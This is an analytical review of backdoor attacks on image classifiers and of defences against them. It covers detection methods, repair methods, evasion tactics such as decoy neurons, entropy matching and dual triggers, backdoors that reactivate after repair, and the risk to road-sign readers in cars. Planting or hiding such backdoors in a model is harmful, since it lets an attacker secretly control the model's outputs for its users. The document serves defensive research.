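The first proof in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" assumes that digital signatures are secure. A dishonest trainer adds a component to the classifier that checks whether slight changes to a picture's pixels contain a valid signature. Only someone with the secret key can make a valid signature, and each picture needs its own. An inspector who can only submit pictures and read the answers then has no feasible way to find a picture on which the honest and backdoored versions differ. An inspector with the weights might still notice the extra component.

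The second proof covers an inspector who also has the weights and the training data, but only for a narrower kind of model, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training sets only the last layer. The dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a slightly altered distribution, and can then change the model's answers by adding a secret pattern to the input. To tell the two distributions apart, the inspector would have to solve a problem related to those that protect some modern encryption.

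The proofs show that no scanner can catch every backdoor, so a clean scan doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. They don't show that ordinary backdoors are hard to find. The second proof doesn't apply to the convolutional networks in this field, because those networks learn their early layers too, and Neural Cleanse finds white-square triggers in them fairly easily. Reese and colleagues cite the work as a reason to repair suspect models as well as scan them, since repair may not require finding the backdoor first.

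### A backdoor with two conditions

Scanners can miss backdoors that don't use cryptography. In prompt learning, a user adapts a network to a new task without changing its weights, by learning a border of pixels to put around every picture. BadBone, an attack by Yang and colleagues, gives such a network a backdoor that works only when both the border and the trigger are present. On networks adapted to CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded about 98% of the time. Without the border, the trigger had no more effect than on a clean network.

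Yang and colleagues ran three scanners on six backdoored networks, three with a target label and three meant only to cause errors. Neural Cleanse scored all six between 1.03 and 1.45, well under its threshold of 2, and ABS also passed them all. MNTD, which takes a vote of 50 classifiers, gave a strong indication of a backdoor in the two networks of one design but mostly missed the other four. The paper doesn't report MNTD's votes on clean networks, so the scanner may have reacted to the design rather than the backdoor.

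Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the result to the scans taking place before the backdoor was active. But in the paper, the scanners examined the networks with the border already in place. Neural Cleanse could be expected to miss the three networks that have no target label. Its failure on the other three is harder to explain, because a small white square was enough to make them produce the target label. Perhaps the adapted networks were so easy to push towards any label that all ten masks were small.

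The test didn't include signs or faces, and Help Net Security reports no known use of the attack outside the laboratory. The attacker must also know roughly what task the user has in mind. For two of the three network designs, the backdoor lowered accuracy on the original ImageNet task by about 4 points. Comparing the downloaded model's accuracy with the original's published accuracy would therefore have given a user reason for suspicion, even though neither Neural Cleanse nor ABS flagged the backdoor.

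## Can poisoned images or triggered inputs be caught?

A defender who has the training images can search them for poisoned samples, and one who has only the finished model can check each picture as it comes in. Either way, the defender may have pictures that contain the trigger, which the scanners in the previous section did not have, but must work out which pictures those are.

### Two groups under one label

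A network can give two pictures the same label for different reasons. It labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of what is printed on it, and a poisoned stop sign "speed limit" because it detects a stop sign with a sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference in the activations, which are the outputs of the network's neurons. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied glasses.)

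The defender trains the network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image. For each label, a program then compresses each image's activations to ten numbers and splits that label's images into two groups using k-means, a standard method for clustering points by distance.

K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the defender has to judge whether the split means anything. There are three ways to do this:

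- **Size.** Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, though the worst cases were 70/30. A class with 15% poisoned samples splits about 85/15.
- **Separation.** A number called the silhouette score measures how distinct the two groups are. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but for warning signs it was 0.09 with and without the poison.
- **Reclassification.** The defender retrains the network without one group and then asks the new network to classify that group. This was the most reliable check, but it takes an extra training run.

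The main test on signs used American road signs cropped to 32×32 pixels. The poisoned samples were stop signs with a Post-it-like square added digitally, labelled as speed limits. K-means separated them from the real speed-limit signs without error, whether 15% or 33% of the class was poisoned. After retraining without the poisoned group, the network classified 45% of that group as stop signs and none as speed limits. A person could also confirm the result by looking at a mosaic of the group, which was full of stop signs with notes on them.

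Chen, Carvalho and colleagues could not plant the backdoor when they poisoned 10% or less of the class, so their test gives no evidence about attacks that need fewer poisoned samples. Guo and colleagues report that poisoned and clean images are hard to separate when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

### The direction that stands out

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from similar data but rank the images instead of grouping them. Let $R(x_i)$ be the list of numbers that a late layer computes for image $i$, and $\bar R$ the average of these lists over all images with the same label. The program finds the direction $v$ along which the lists vary most and gives each image an outlier score:

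$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Suppose nine clean images are at 0 along this direction and one poisoned image is at 10. The average is 1, so each clean image scores 1 and the poisoned one scores 81. The defender estimates the maximum number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring images, and retrains the network from scratch.

Tran and colleagues prove that the ranking works if the poisoned and clean images are far enough apart. If a share $\varepsilon < 1/2$ of the class is poisoned and the variance within each group is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, it is enough for the two groups' averages to be $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ apart. This distance is about 7.7$\sigma$ when 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5$\sigma$ when 1% is, so the condition is hardest to meet when an attacker needs only a few poisoned images.

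Tests of the method used CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 poisoned samples added to a class of 5,000. The trigger was a single pixel or a small X or L. In most runs the method removed all or all but a few of the poisoned samples. In its worst run, it missed 57 of 250, but the backdoor there was weak, with an attack success rate of 74%. Retraining still reduced that rate to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

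The method also discards many good images, because the defender doesn't know the target label and has to remove images from every class. A defender who expected up to 500 poisoned samples would discard 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total. CIFAR-10 is large enough that clean accuracy stayed at about 92 to 93%, but a face dataset with a few dozen photographs of each person has fewer images to lose.

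### Blending pictures to test an input

A trigger that works on any picture should still work when that picture is blended with another. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to check pictures while the model is in use. It makes $N$ copies of the incoming picture, blends each with a different clean picture and classifies the results. The network's answers should vary if the original is clean, so if they hardly change, the picture probably contains a trigger.

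The program measures this with entropy, which is 0 when the network is certain of one class and highest when it rates all classes as equally likely. With $p_{nk}$ for the probability of class $k$ in blend $n$, the average is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k} p_{nk}\log_2 p_{nk}$$

Here is an example with invented probabilities for the three-class sign reader, in the order stop, speed limit, warning:

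| Stop sign blended with | Probabilities, no trigger (%) | Entropy | Probabilities, with trigger (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speed-limit sign | 50, 50, 0 | 1.00 | 1, 98, 1 | 0.16 |
| A warning sign | 40, 10, 50 | 1.36 | 1, 98, 1 | 0.16 |
| Another stop sign | 90, 5, 5 | 0.57 | 1, 98, 1 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.98 | | 0.16 |

The defender sets the threshold using only clean pictures. For German signs (GTSRB), the average entropy of clean pictures was 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.19. If the entropies follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.081 should flag 1% of clean pictures by mistake. At that setting, STRIP caught all 2,000 test pictures with the trigger. It also caught every triggered picture in the main CIFAR-10 tests. The paper's claim that STRIP always misses under 1% at this setting is slightly too strong, because it missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a white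 square.

STRIP needed ten blends per picture to detect triggers on the German traffic signs. The blends added 6.1 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6, more than doubling the time per picture, although they can run in parallel. STRIP also worked against a faint Hello Kitty image spread over the whole picture, while Neural Cleanse works poorly on triggers that large.

STRIP is much weaker against a trigger that works only on pictures from certain classes. Gao and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 backdoor that worked on seven of the ten classes. The entropies of clean and triggered pictures still differed, but a defender would have needed examples with the trigger to tell them apart, and they concede that STRIP is not effective in this case. This backdoor depends on the kind of object in the picture as well as on the trigger, and blending presumably hides what the object is.

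### Four defences against real objects

All of these tests used triggers edited into image files. Wenger and colleagues ran the three methods, along with Neural Cleanse, on their networks with backdoors triggered by objects people wore. They left out the earrings, which had worked poorly as a trigger. The figures for Neural Cleanse are the share of backdoored networks it flagged, and the others are the share of poisoned or triggered photographs found, in per cent:

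| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 60 | 44 | 43 | 34 |
| Sunglasses | 10 | 41 | 47 | 41 |
| Tattoo, outline | 0 | 43 | 54 | 11 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0 | 44 | 48 | 21 |
| White tape | 30 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Bandana | 0 | 45 | 42 | 39 |

Neural Cleanse assumes a small, fixed trigger, which a bandana is not.

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures both rely on a clear difference between the network's activations for poisoned and clean images. Wenger and colleagues found that these activations overlapped, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. They suggest that the network already has features for real objects, so a scarf used as a trigger doesn't produce the unusual activity that a square of pixels does.

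This evidence is weaker than it looks. According to the caption, the correlations come from a network with a sunglasses backdoor. If all six objects were tested on that network, five of them were not triggers, and there was no reason to expect it to react strongly to them. Sunglasses, the actual trigger, had the lowest correlation in both layers measured.

The high poisoning rate is another possible explanation. At 25%, the training set had about 143 poisoned photographs under the target's name and only 43 clean ones. Both methods rely on the poison being a minority of the class. If seven of the ten images in the earlier example were poisoned and lay at 10, with the clean ones at 0, the average would be 7. The clean images would then score 49 and the poisoned ones 9, so the defender would remove the clean ones first. The rule of removing one and a half times the number of poisoned samples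 would delete the whole class.

Activation Clustering's false alarms fit this explanation. It wrongly flagged 58 to 74% of clean photographs, a larger share than it caught of the poisoned ones, as expected if it treated the smaller group as the poison. So the experiment shows that these two methods fail when an attacker supplies most of a class, but it can't show how much of the failure is due to the objects being real. Testing a few poisoned photographs in a large class would help separate the effect of real objects from the effect of the high share of poison.

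Partial detection also did little to weaken the attack. After the researchers removed the images Spectral Signatures had flagged and retrained the network, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. About 80 poisoned photographs remained, nearly twice the original number of clean ones.

STRIP's poor results are better evidence that real-object triggers are harder to detect, because STRIP tests one picture at a time and doesn't need the poisoned pictures to be a minority. It relies on the trigger still working after the picture is blended with others. A bright, sharp pattern often does, but Wenger and colleagues found that real objects became less visible, so the network's outputs varied much as they would for a clean picture. The same can happen to the white square in the first worked example. An equal blend with a grey picture of brightness 0.4 lowers the square's brightness to 0.7. The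 white-square filter then gives 6.3 − 8 = −1.7, which ReLU turns into 0, so the backdoor stays inactive.

STRIP still did better than chance. The researchers set it to flag 5% of clean pictures, and it flagged 11% of the pictures with the outline tattoo and 41% of the pictures with sunglasses. But it would miss an attacker in sunglasses more than half the time.

### Painting over parts of the picture

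Newer detectors drop some of these assumptions. Abbasi and colleagues describe TeCo, which corrupts a picture in various ways and checks how consistent the network's predictions are. They also describe statistical methods that guarantee a limit on false alarms, and methods that use a small batch of incoming pictures both to detect a backdoor and to repair the network.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes TRIM, a defence that tries to remove the trigger from the picture. The defender needs no training data or access to the network's weights. A separate program divides the picture into regions, and TRIM ignores any that cover more than a quarter of it, since these are probably the main object or the background. It paints over the remaining regions one at a time with plausible content, classifies the picture again, and marks a region as suspicious if the label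 changes. Finally, it paints over all the suspicious regions at once and uses the network's label for the result.

Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced average attack success from 97.9% to 3.8% and average clean accuracy from 91.9% to 85.8%. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, average attack success fell from 78.5% to 5.1% and clean accuracy from 81.6% to 76.8%. One of the five ImageNet attacks succeeded only 10% of the time without TRIM, which lowers the 78.5% average. The false alarm rates the paper reports range from 2.9% to 6.2%. TRIM did worst against triggers that differ from picture to picture, which still succeeded 16.3% of the time.

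TRIM lowers clean accuracy by about 5 or 6 points, which is a large loss to accept if most models have no backdoor. This probably happens because TRIM sometimes paints over something the network needs. On a road sign that could be the lettering, though the experiments included neither signs nor faces.

The better painting method takes 5.9 seconds per region on a good graphics card, and a simple one takes 0.02 seconds. The paper reports a painting time of about 7 seconds for a whole ImageNet picture, which is hard to reconcile with an average of about 50 regions per picture. TRIM saves time by keeping a record of regions it has already checked. After 1,000 ImageNet pictures it had to repaint only 28% of regions, but at 5.9 seconds each that would still take over a minute per picture.

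One of the attacks is called "Physical", but it is a simulation. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not photograph real triggers.

### Asking five chatbots about a face

A person checking training photographs might notice an odd sticker on someone's cheek, and vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can now do some of this checking. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) gave each picture to five such models: Grok-3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1. They prompted the models to look for signs such as stickers, unnatural makeup, grainy noise and accessories that seemed digitally inserted. Their system, TrueBiometric, flagged a picture if at least three models found something suspicious.

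The researchers tested it on 100 pictures from each of three datasets, with triggers added digitally to 10 to 17 of them. The triggers were either makeup or patches from a hidden-trigger attack.

| Dataset | Poisoned pictures found | Clean pictures wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged by GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 10 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| LFW (faces) | 17 of 17 | 1 of 83 | 0 of 83 |
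| CIFAR-10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 2 of 90 |

This is a promising start, but the samples are small. Even with no misses in 27 poisoned faces, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. The vote was also no better than its best member, GPT-4.1, which found every poisoned picture and raised fewer false alarms on faces. The other models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 48% of the clean PubFig faces and missed all ten poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

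TrueBiometric then tries to correct the flagged pictures. It uses a second classifier, trained only on clean pictures, and changes the pixels step by step to reduce that classifier's loss on the person's true label until it identifies the person correctly. This worked on every flagged picture, so Wahida and colleagues report complete success at neutralising triggers.

That result means little for a system in use. The correction needs the person's true identity, which is what a face recogniser is supposed to find out. It also needs a network with no backdoor, and an owner who had one could use it instead. The method is the same one that produces adversarial examples, so if allowed to change the picture enough, it could probably produce almost any name, and the changes here were large. The largest change to a colour value averaged about 57 out of 255 on PubFig and 85 on LFW.

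Correcting training images makes more sense than correcting inputs at test time, because training images come with labels. In dirty-label poisoning, though, the attacker gives the poisoned images false labels, so the correction would push a stranger's face towards the name the attacker wanted.

The paper says the method needs little computation because the amount grows only in proportion to the number of pictures. It gives no price or time per picture, though it acknowledges delays, usage limits and privacy problems with commercial models. Each picture takes five queries, so screening the 600,000 YouTube Faces images in the glasses experiments would take three million. The researchers also read the models' answers themselves to decide whether each meant "clean" or "poisoned". If the system were used to control entry at a door, it would have to send every visitor's face to four companies.

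Wahida and colleagues report no test with objects that people actually wore. Real sunglasses would be much harder to handle, because nothing in the photograph would be fake. The models would either ignore the sunglasses and let the attacker through, or flag everyone who wore them.

### Attackers who know the defence

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues discussed, but did not test, how an attacker might evade Activation Clustering. They argued that the attacker would have to make poisoned images produce activations similar to those of real images of the target class, without knowing which network the victim would train. They saw no obvious way to do this.

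A clean-label attack published the following year came close, though its attacker knows more about the victim's network. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The researchers specified which class to search. The method flagged 135 images in each class, but for most pairs of source and target classes, none of them were poisoned. A random selection of 135 images would have included about 17 poisoned ones, so the poisoned images must have looked more typical of their class than the clean ones, at least along the direction the method examines.

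Gao and colleagues tried to evade STRIP, their own defence. They blended poisoned samples with other pictures, gave the blends random labels and added them to the training set. The network learned to give varied answers to blended pictures even when they contained the trigger, and the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. But the entropy of the network's answers to blended clean pictures rose above 3, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten classes. An owner could notice this while setting the detection threshold.

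*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack that removes this difference in entropy. The attacker retrains the network with an extra loss term that makes the entropies of clean and triggered pictures match, so no threshold can separate them. The attacker must control the training, so someone who can only add pictures to a dataset could not do this.

Neither of the newer methods has been tested against a backdoor designed to evade it. An obvious way to evade TRIM is to put two stickers on a sign, either of which can activate the backdoor. Painting over one sticker at a time would not change the label, so TRIM would flag neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge the problem, although only 3.5% of attacks succeeded in their test with two triggers.

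## Can a backdoor be removed from a trained network?

The owner of a suspect network can train a new one, but a buyer may have neither the training data nor the computing power. They can instead try to repair the network, usually with a small set of trusted pictures. A good repair lowers the attack success rate to that of a network without a backdoor and only slightly reduces clean accuracy.

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which here means training the network a little further on clean pictures. This often leaves the backdoor in place. In the worked example, the white-square filter outputs 0 on clean pictures, so training on them doesn't correct it. Fine-tuning also keeps the last layer, and the weight of 8 there is unchanged for the same reason. Even a week of fine-tuning could leave both as they were, unless the software also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, as many programs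 do.

### Removing the quietest neurons

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg deal with silent neurons by deleting them first:

1. The owner runs clean pictures through the network and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. A "neuron" here is a whole filter.
2. The owner removes the neurons one by one, quietest first, and stops when clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount, such as 4 points.
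3. The owner fine-tunes what is left on clean pictures, which recovers some of the lost accuracy.

Pruning first removes neurons that neither ordinary pictures nor the backdoor use, then the backdoor neurons, and then the neurons that ordinary pictures need. In the tests, the backdoor's success rate fell sharply once 68 to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't observe this drop, so they can only judge when to stop by the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

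An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that are active on clean pictures and leave the idle neurons in place as decoys, so that pruning removes the decoys first. On the face network, pruning disabled such a backdoor only after accuracy on clean pictures had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning can still change the backdoor neurons, because they are active on clean pictures.

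The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in per cent:

| Network | Attacker | No repair | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Faces | Expects pruning | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Signs | Ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Signs | Expects pruning | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

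In the face-recognition network, where the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor, so this result is not evidence that pruning helps. The explanation above also does not easily account for it, because the researchers found neurons in this network that responded to the sunglasses and were inactive on clean faces. Perhaps the rest of the network changed enough to outweigh them.

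Pruning made a large difference on signs, though success is measured differently there. The trigger was a Post-it note meant to cause any wrong label, and the success rate is the share of clean accuracy lost when the note is present. After Fine-Pruning the rate was 28.8%, which means the detector correctly read about 62% of signs with the note, compared with under 1% before. The detector with no backdoor in "BadNets" has a rate of about 9%, because the note causes some errors there too. Fine-Pruning therefore removed most of the sign backdoor but probably not all of it.

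It may also do more harm to other networks. Wang and colleagues found that it quickly reduced the accuracy of their network for recognising German traffic signs (GTSRB).

### Training the network to ignore the trigger

Wang and colleagues' scanner, Neural Cleanse, recovers a patch that sets off the backdoor, and the owner can use this patch for the repair. They took 10% of the clean training pictures, pasted the patch onto a fifth of these, kept the correct labels and trained for one epoch. The trigger neurons are now active during training, and each stop sign with the patch that the network calls a speed limit produces a large loss. The table again shows clean accuracy and attack success, in per cent. Wang and colleagues measured success with the attacker's original trigger:

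| Network | Before | Clean pictures only | With recovered patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | 96.5 / 97.4 | 92.0 / 95.7 | 92.9 / 0.1 |
| YouTube Faces | 97.5 / 97.2 | 97.8 / 95.1 | 97.9 / 6.7 |
| PubFig | 95.7 / 97.0 | 97.7 / 93.3 | 97.4 / 6.1 |
| VGG-Face, square | 70.8 / 99.9 | 79.5 / 10.9 | 79.2 / 3.7 |
| VGG-Face, watermark | 71.4 / 97.6 | 79.5 / 0.0 | 78.8 / 0.0 |

The sign network lost 3.6 points of accuracy, but it lost more when trained only on clean pictures, so the patch did not cause the loss.

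Wang and colleagues retrained a backdoored YouTube Faces network on clean pictures alone for one epoch, which barely weakened the backdoor. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg removed a backdoor from a network trained on the same dataset, also using only clean pictures, but they continued until the network stopped improving. The triggers also differed (a small white square in the first study and a pair of sunglasses in the second), so it's unclear which difference mattered.

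Wang and colleagues suggest that the backdoors in the two VGG-Face networks are fragile because they were built around chosen neurons, so resetting a few key neurons disables them, whereas ordinary poisoning changes every layer.

Wang and colleagues also tried pruning the neurons that the recovered patch activates most. On the VGG-Face network with the square trigger, removing 30% of the neurons cut the recovered patch's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. An owner, who has only the recovered patch to test with, would have thought the network was nearly clean.

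This kind of repair works only if the scanner finds the backdoor first. Missed backdoors are a greater problem than false alarms, since repairing wrongly flagged labels lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. BPO, an image defence that Huang and colleagues published in 2026, avoids the search by having the defender plant a second backdoor and then train the network to unlearn it. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) adapted BPO to a text search system, where the defender's backdoor disappeared completely but the attacker's remained. Because BPO was designed for images, this result is only weak evidence against it.

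### Copying a teacher's attention

In *BackdoorBench* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues compared nine defences, including the three described next. (They are not the group that tested fluorescent ink.)

Neural Attention Distillation, or NAD, starts by fine-tuning a copy of the network on clean pictures. This copy is the teacher. The owner then fine-tunes the original network, the student, with an extra penalty whenever its attention differs from the teacher's. "Attention" here is a map of where in the picture a layer responds strongly. For each position, the program adds up the squared outputs of all the layer's filters:

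$$A(i,j)=\sum_c F_c(i,j)^2$$

Neural attention distillation (NAD) trains the backdoored network to match the attention maps of a fine-tuned copy, the teacher, on clean pictures. The teacher keeps any part of the backdoor that fine-tuning didn't remove. The white-square filter outputs 0 on clean pictures and so adds nothing to either network's map, which means NAD would leave it unchanged, as fine-tuning does. NAD can help only if the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary recognition, as it probably does in many real networks.

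### Disturbing the weights

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) can find silent neurons even when the trigger is unknown. *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains that ANP is based on the observation that backdoor neurons are more sensitive than others to changes in their weights.

Suppose the program raises the white-square filter's nine weights by 40%, to 1.4, and moves its bias 40% closer to zero, from −8 to −4.8. On a clean stop sign where every pixel has brightness 0.5, the filter used to give 4.5 − 8 = −3.5, which ReLU turned into 0. It now gives 6.3 − 4.8 = 1.5. Multiplied by 8, this adds 12 to the "speed limit" score, so the network misreads the sign.

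ANP gives each neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. It then looks for masks that keep the loss on clean pictures low, both with the weights as they are and under the most harmful change $\delta$ of up to $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_m \;\; \alpha\,L(m) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon} L(m,\delta)$$

Neurons that can do a lot of harm get small masks, and the program removes neurons whose masks fall below a threshold. The usual settings are 0.2 for $\alpha$ and 0.4 for $\varepsilon$.

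### Training on poisoned data anyway

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) is for someone who has a suspect training set but hasn't trained the network yet. Networks often learn a trigger faster than they learn what a stop sign looks like, so the loss on poisoned samples drops first, and ABL uses this to find some of them. To test ABL, *BackdoorBench* trained a network for 20 epochs, set aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss and trained for 60 more epochs on the rest. For a final 20 epochs it ran training in reverse on the set-aside pictures, raising their loss so that the network unlearned the link between trigger and label. ABL doesn't need to catch every poisoned sample, because they usually share a trigger.

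If the 1% contains no poisoned samples, ABL has nothing to unlearn. This happened with Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training set. When the attacker had poisoned 10%, all 500 pictures that ABL set aside were poisoned.

### Which repair works best?

In the benchmark, fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse, NAD and ANP used clean pictures equal to 5% of the training set (2,500 for CIFAR-10, about 1,960 for GTSRB and 5,000 for Tiny ImageNet). ABL needs no clean pictures, but it needs the whole training set and control of the training. The benchmark has no face dataset, and 5% of a set with a few dozen photographs per person would be only two or three photographs of each person. For PubFig, Wang and colleagues used all the training pictures.

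These are the results for ANP and ABL on one type of convolutional network at a poisoning rate of 10%, from the benchmark's supplement. Each cell gives clean accuracy and attack success, in per cent:

| Pictures | Trigger | No repair | ANP | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | White square | 91.3 / 95.0 | 86.9 / 8.1 | 83.0 / 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Stripes (SIG) | 84.5 / 97.2 | 82.4 / 1.7 | 56.9 / 0.0 |
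| CIFAR-10 | Different for each picture | 90.9 / 89.2 | 90.6 / 2.4 | 78.6 / 93.3 |
| GTSRB | White square | 97.6 / 94.8 | 97.6 / 16.5 | 93.8 / 0.0 |
| GTSRB | Different for each picture | 97.2 / 97.4 | 96.9 / 0.0 | 29.5 / 68.6 |

ABL removed the white-square backdoor completely but lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points, while ANP removed only part of the backdoor. Against the Input-aware attack, whose triggers differ from picture to picture, ANP did far better and ABL did more harm than good. That comparison is somewhat artificial, though, because the attacker runs the training in this attack, so a victim would have no chance to use ABL.

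How well a defence works can depend as much on the network as on the attack. On VGG-19, another convolutional design, the white square still worked on 90.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures after ABL. On GTSRB, four of its five settings produced a network with 0.48% clean accuracy and 100% attack success, which evidently gave every sign the target label.

ANP depends heavily on its threshold. For the white square on GTSRB, raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 cut attack success from 16.5% to 0.1% and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.6 cut attack success to 0.1% but also reduced accuracy to 70.3%. An owner can measure the accuracy but not the attack success, so they have no good way to choose a threshold. Wu and colleagues therefore mostly kept each method's settings fixed, which seems fairer than reporting the best result of a search that no owner could run.

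The ranking also changes with larger pictures. At a poisoning rate of 5%, ANP did well against every attack on CIFAR-10, while ABL was very effective against every attack on Tiny ImageNet. In an expanded benchmark, also called *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran 16 defences against 12 attacks and found that most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller pictures or fewer classes. Most defences worked against the white square, but on each of the four datasets many still failed against the blended Hello Kitty image, which dates from 2017.

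Their summary score for a defence averages the drop in attack success and 1 minus the drop in clean accuracy, so doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence can score higher than that and still leave the network too inaccurate to use. In the 2022 tests, fine-tuning a transformer scored 0.66 because it cut the white-square attack's success rate from 94.1 to 8.8%, but it also cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.6 to 42.0%. Wu and colleagues suggest that defences for convolutional networks may not suit transformers. However, they reused the settings from the convolutional networks, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

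A cautious attacker who poisons fewer pictures may leave a backdoor that is harder to remove. With Turner's attack, a network trained at a 5% poisoning rate classified 99% of the clean repair pictures correctly before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had few errors to correct and changed the network little. At a 10% rate, the network classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more.

Even when the attack success rate is low, the network may still mislabel pictures that contain the trigger. After ANP, the CIFAR-10 stripes produced the target label 1.7% of the time, but the network gave the right label to only 59.7% of striped pictures. This gap was largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has the most classes. For a road sign, a wrong label could still be dangerous even if the attacker didn't choose it.

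### Backdoors that come back

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether repaired networks had really lost their backdoors. They trained the networks for five more epochs on 1,000 pictures, a few of which had the trigger and the target label (fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate). All five repair methods had reduced attack success to a low level, but it rose sharply after this retraining. The average recovery was about 82% for ANP and 85% for the fine-tuning method FST.

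Networks that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same 1,000 pictures, so the repaired networks must have kept some of the original backdoor. Networks fine-tuned on the attacker's exact trigger with correct labels also resisted relearning the backdoor. Owners rarely have the exact trigger, and a recovered one may not be good enough, since BTI-DBF, one of the five methods that failed, uses recovered triggers.

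For a backdoor to return, somebody has to supply new poisoned samples. The test doesn't show that it returns after further training on clean pictures alone. But a company that keeps adding pictures from the road or the web to its training set might give the same attacker a second chance, and a handful of poisoned samples could be enough this time.

A backdoor can be revived without retraining the network. Min and colleagues computed slight changes, of at most 16 on the 0–255 colour scale, to pictures that already had the trigger, and the changed pictures set off the backdoor in repaired networks. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also reports that the original backdoor survives in repaired models and that an altered trigger can reactivate it. Such changes resemble adversarial examples, and Min and colleagues' first version also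 made networks without a backdoor misclassify pictures. They added a term to the calculation to suppress this effect.

Their explanation is that most repairs don't move the weights far enough. They examined the networks along the straight line between the repaired and the backdoored weights. Fine-tuning on the exact trigger had moved the network well away from the region where the backdoor works. The other repairs had left it close to the edge of that region, and a little training moved it back in. To prevent this, they propose Path-Aware Minimization, which uses recovered triggers to compute each correction on a mixture of the two sets of weights, then applies it to the repaired network. In their tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, this kept attack success low even after the five epochs of retraining.

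## Would a backdoored sign reader endanger a real car?

Most backdoor tests on road signs end when the network mislabels a picture. In a car, that label goes through several more steps before it affects the brakes, and those steps can cancel the error or prolong it.

### From camera to brakes

A detector finds the signs in a camera picture and draws a box around each one, and a classifier names the sign in each box. Some networks, such as the BadNets detector, do both jobs. The camera takes about 20 pictures a second, so tracking software works out which boxes show the same sign and combines their labels. Some cars also compare the result with a speed limit stored in a map. Depending on the car, the software then shows the driver a symbol, gives a warning, limits the speed or passes the sign to a planning program that decides how to drive.

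Most cars use sign reading only to assist a driver. The EU made intelligent speed assistance compulsory for new models in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in 2024, according to ITS International's timetable. An annex to the rules from the Council of the European Union requires the system to display the speed limit and either warn a driver who exceeds it or control the car's speed. The European Commission says the driver is always in full control.

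If a backdoor made such a system read a 50 km/h sign as 100, a driver doing 90 would get no warning. If it made a 100 sign read as 30, the car might warn the driver or try to slow down, and the driver could override it. A misread stop sign would make no difference, because the system deals only with speed limits.

ETSC's *New legislation will boost availability of digital speed limit information* reports that the better systems use maps as well as cameras. Maps protect against backdoors less than one might expect. A recital (explanatory introduction) to the EU rules, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), says that real numerical speed limit signs should always take precedence over other information in the car. The software reads signs only through the camera, so a car designed on this principle could follow a confident misreading even when its map is correct.

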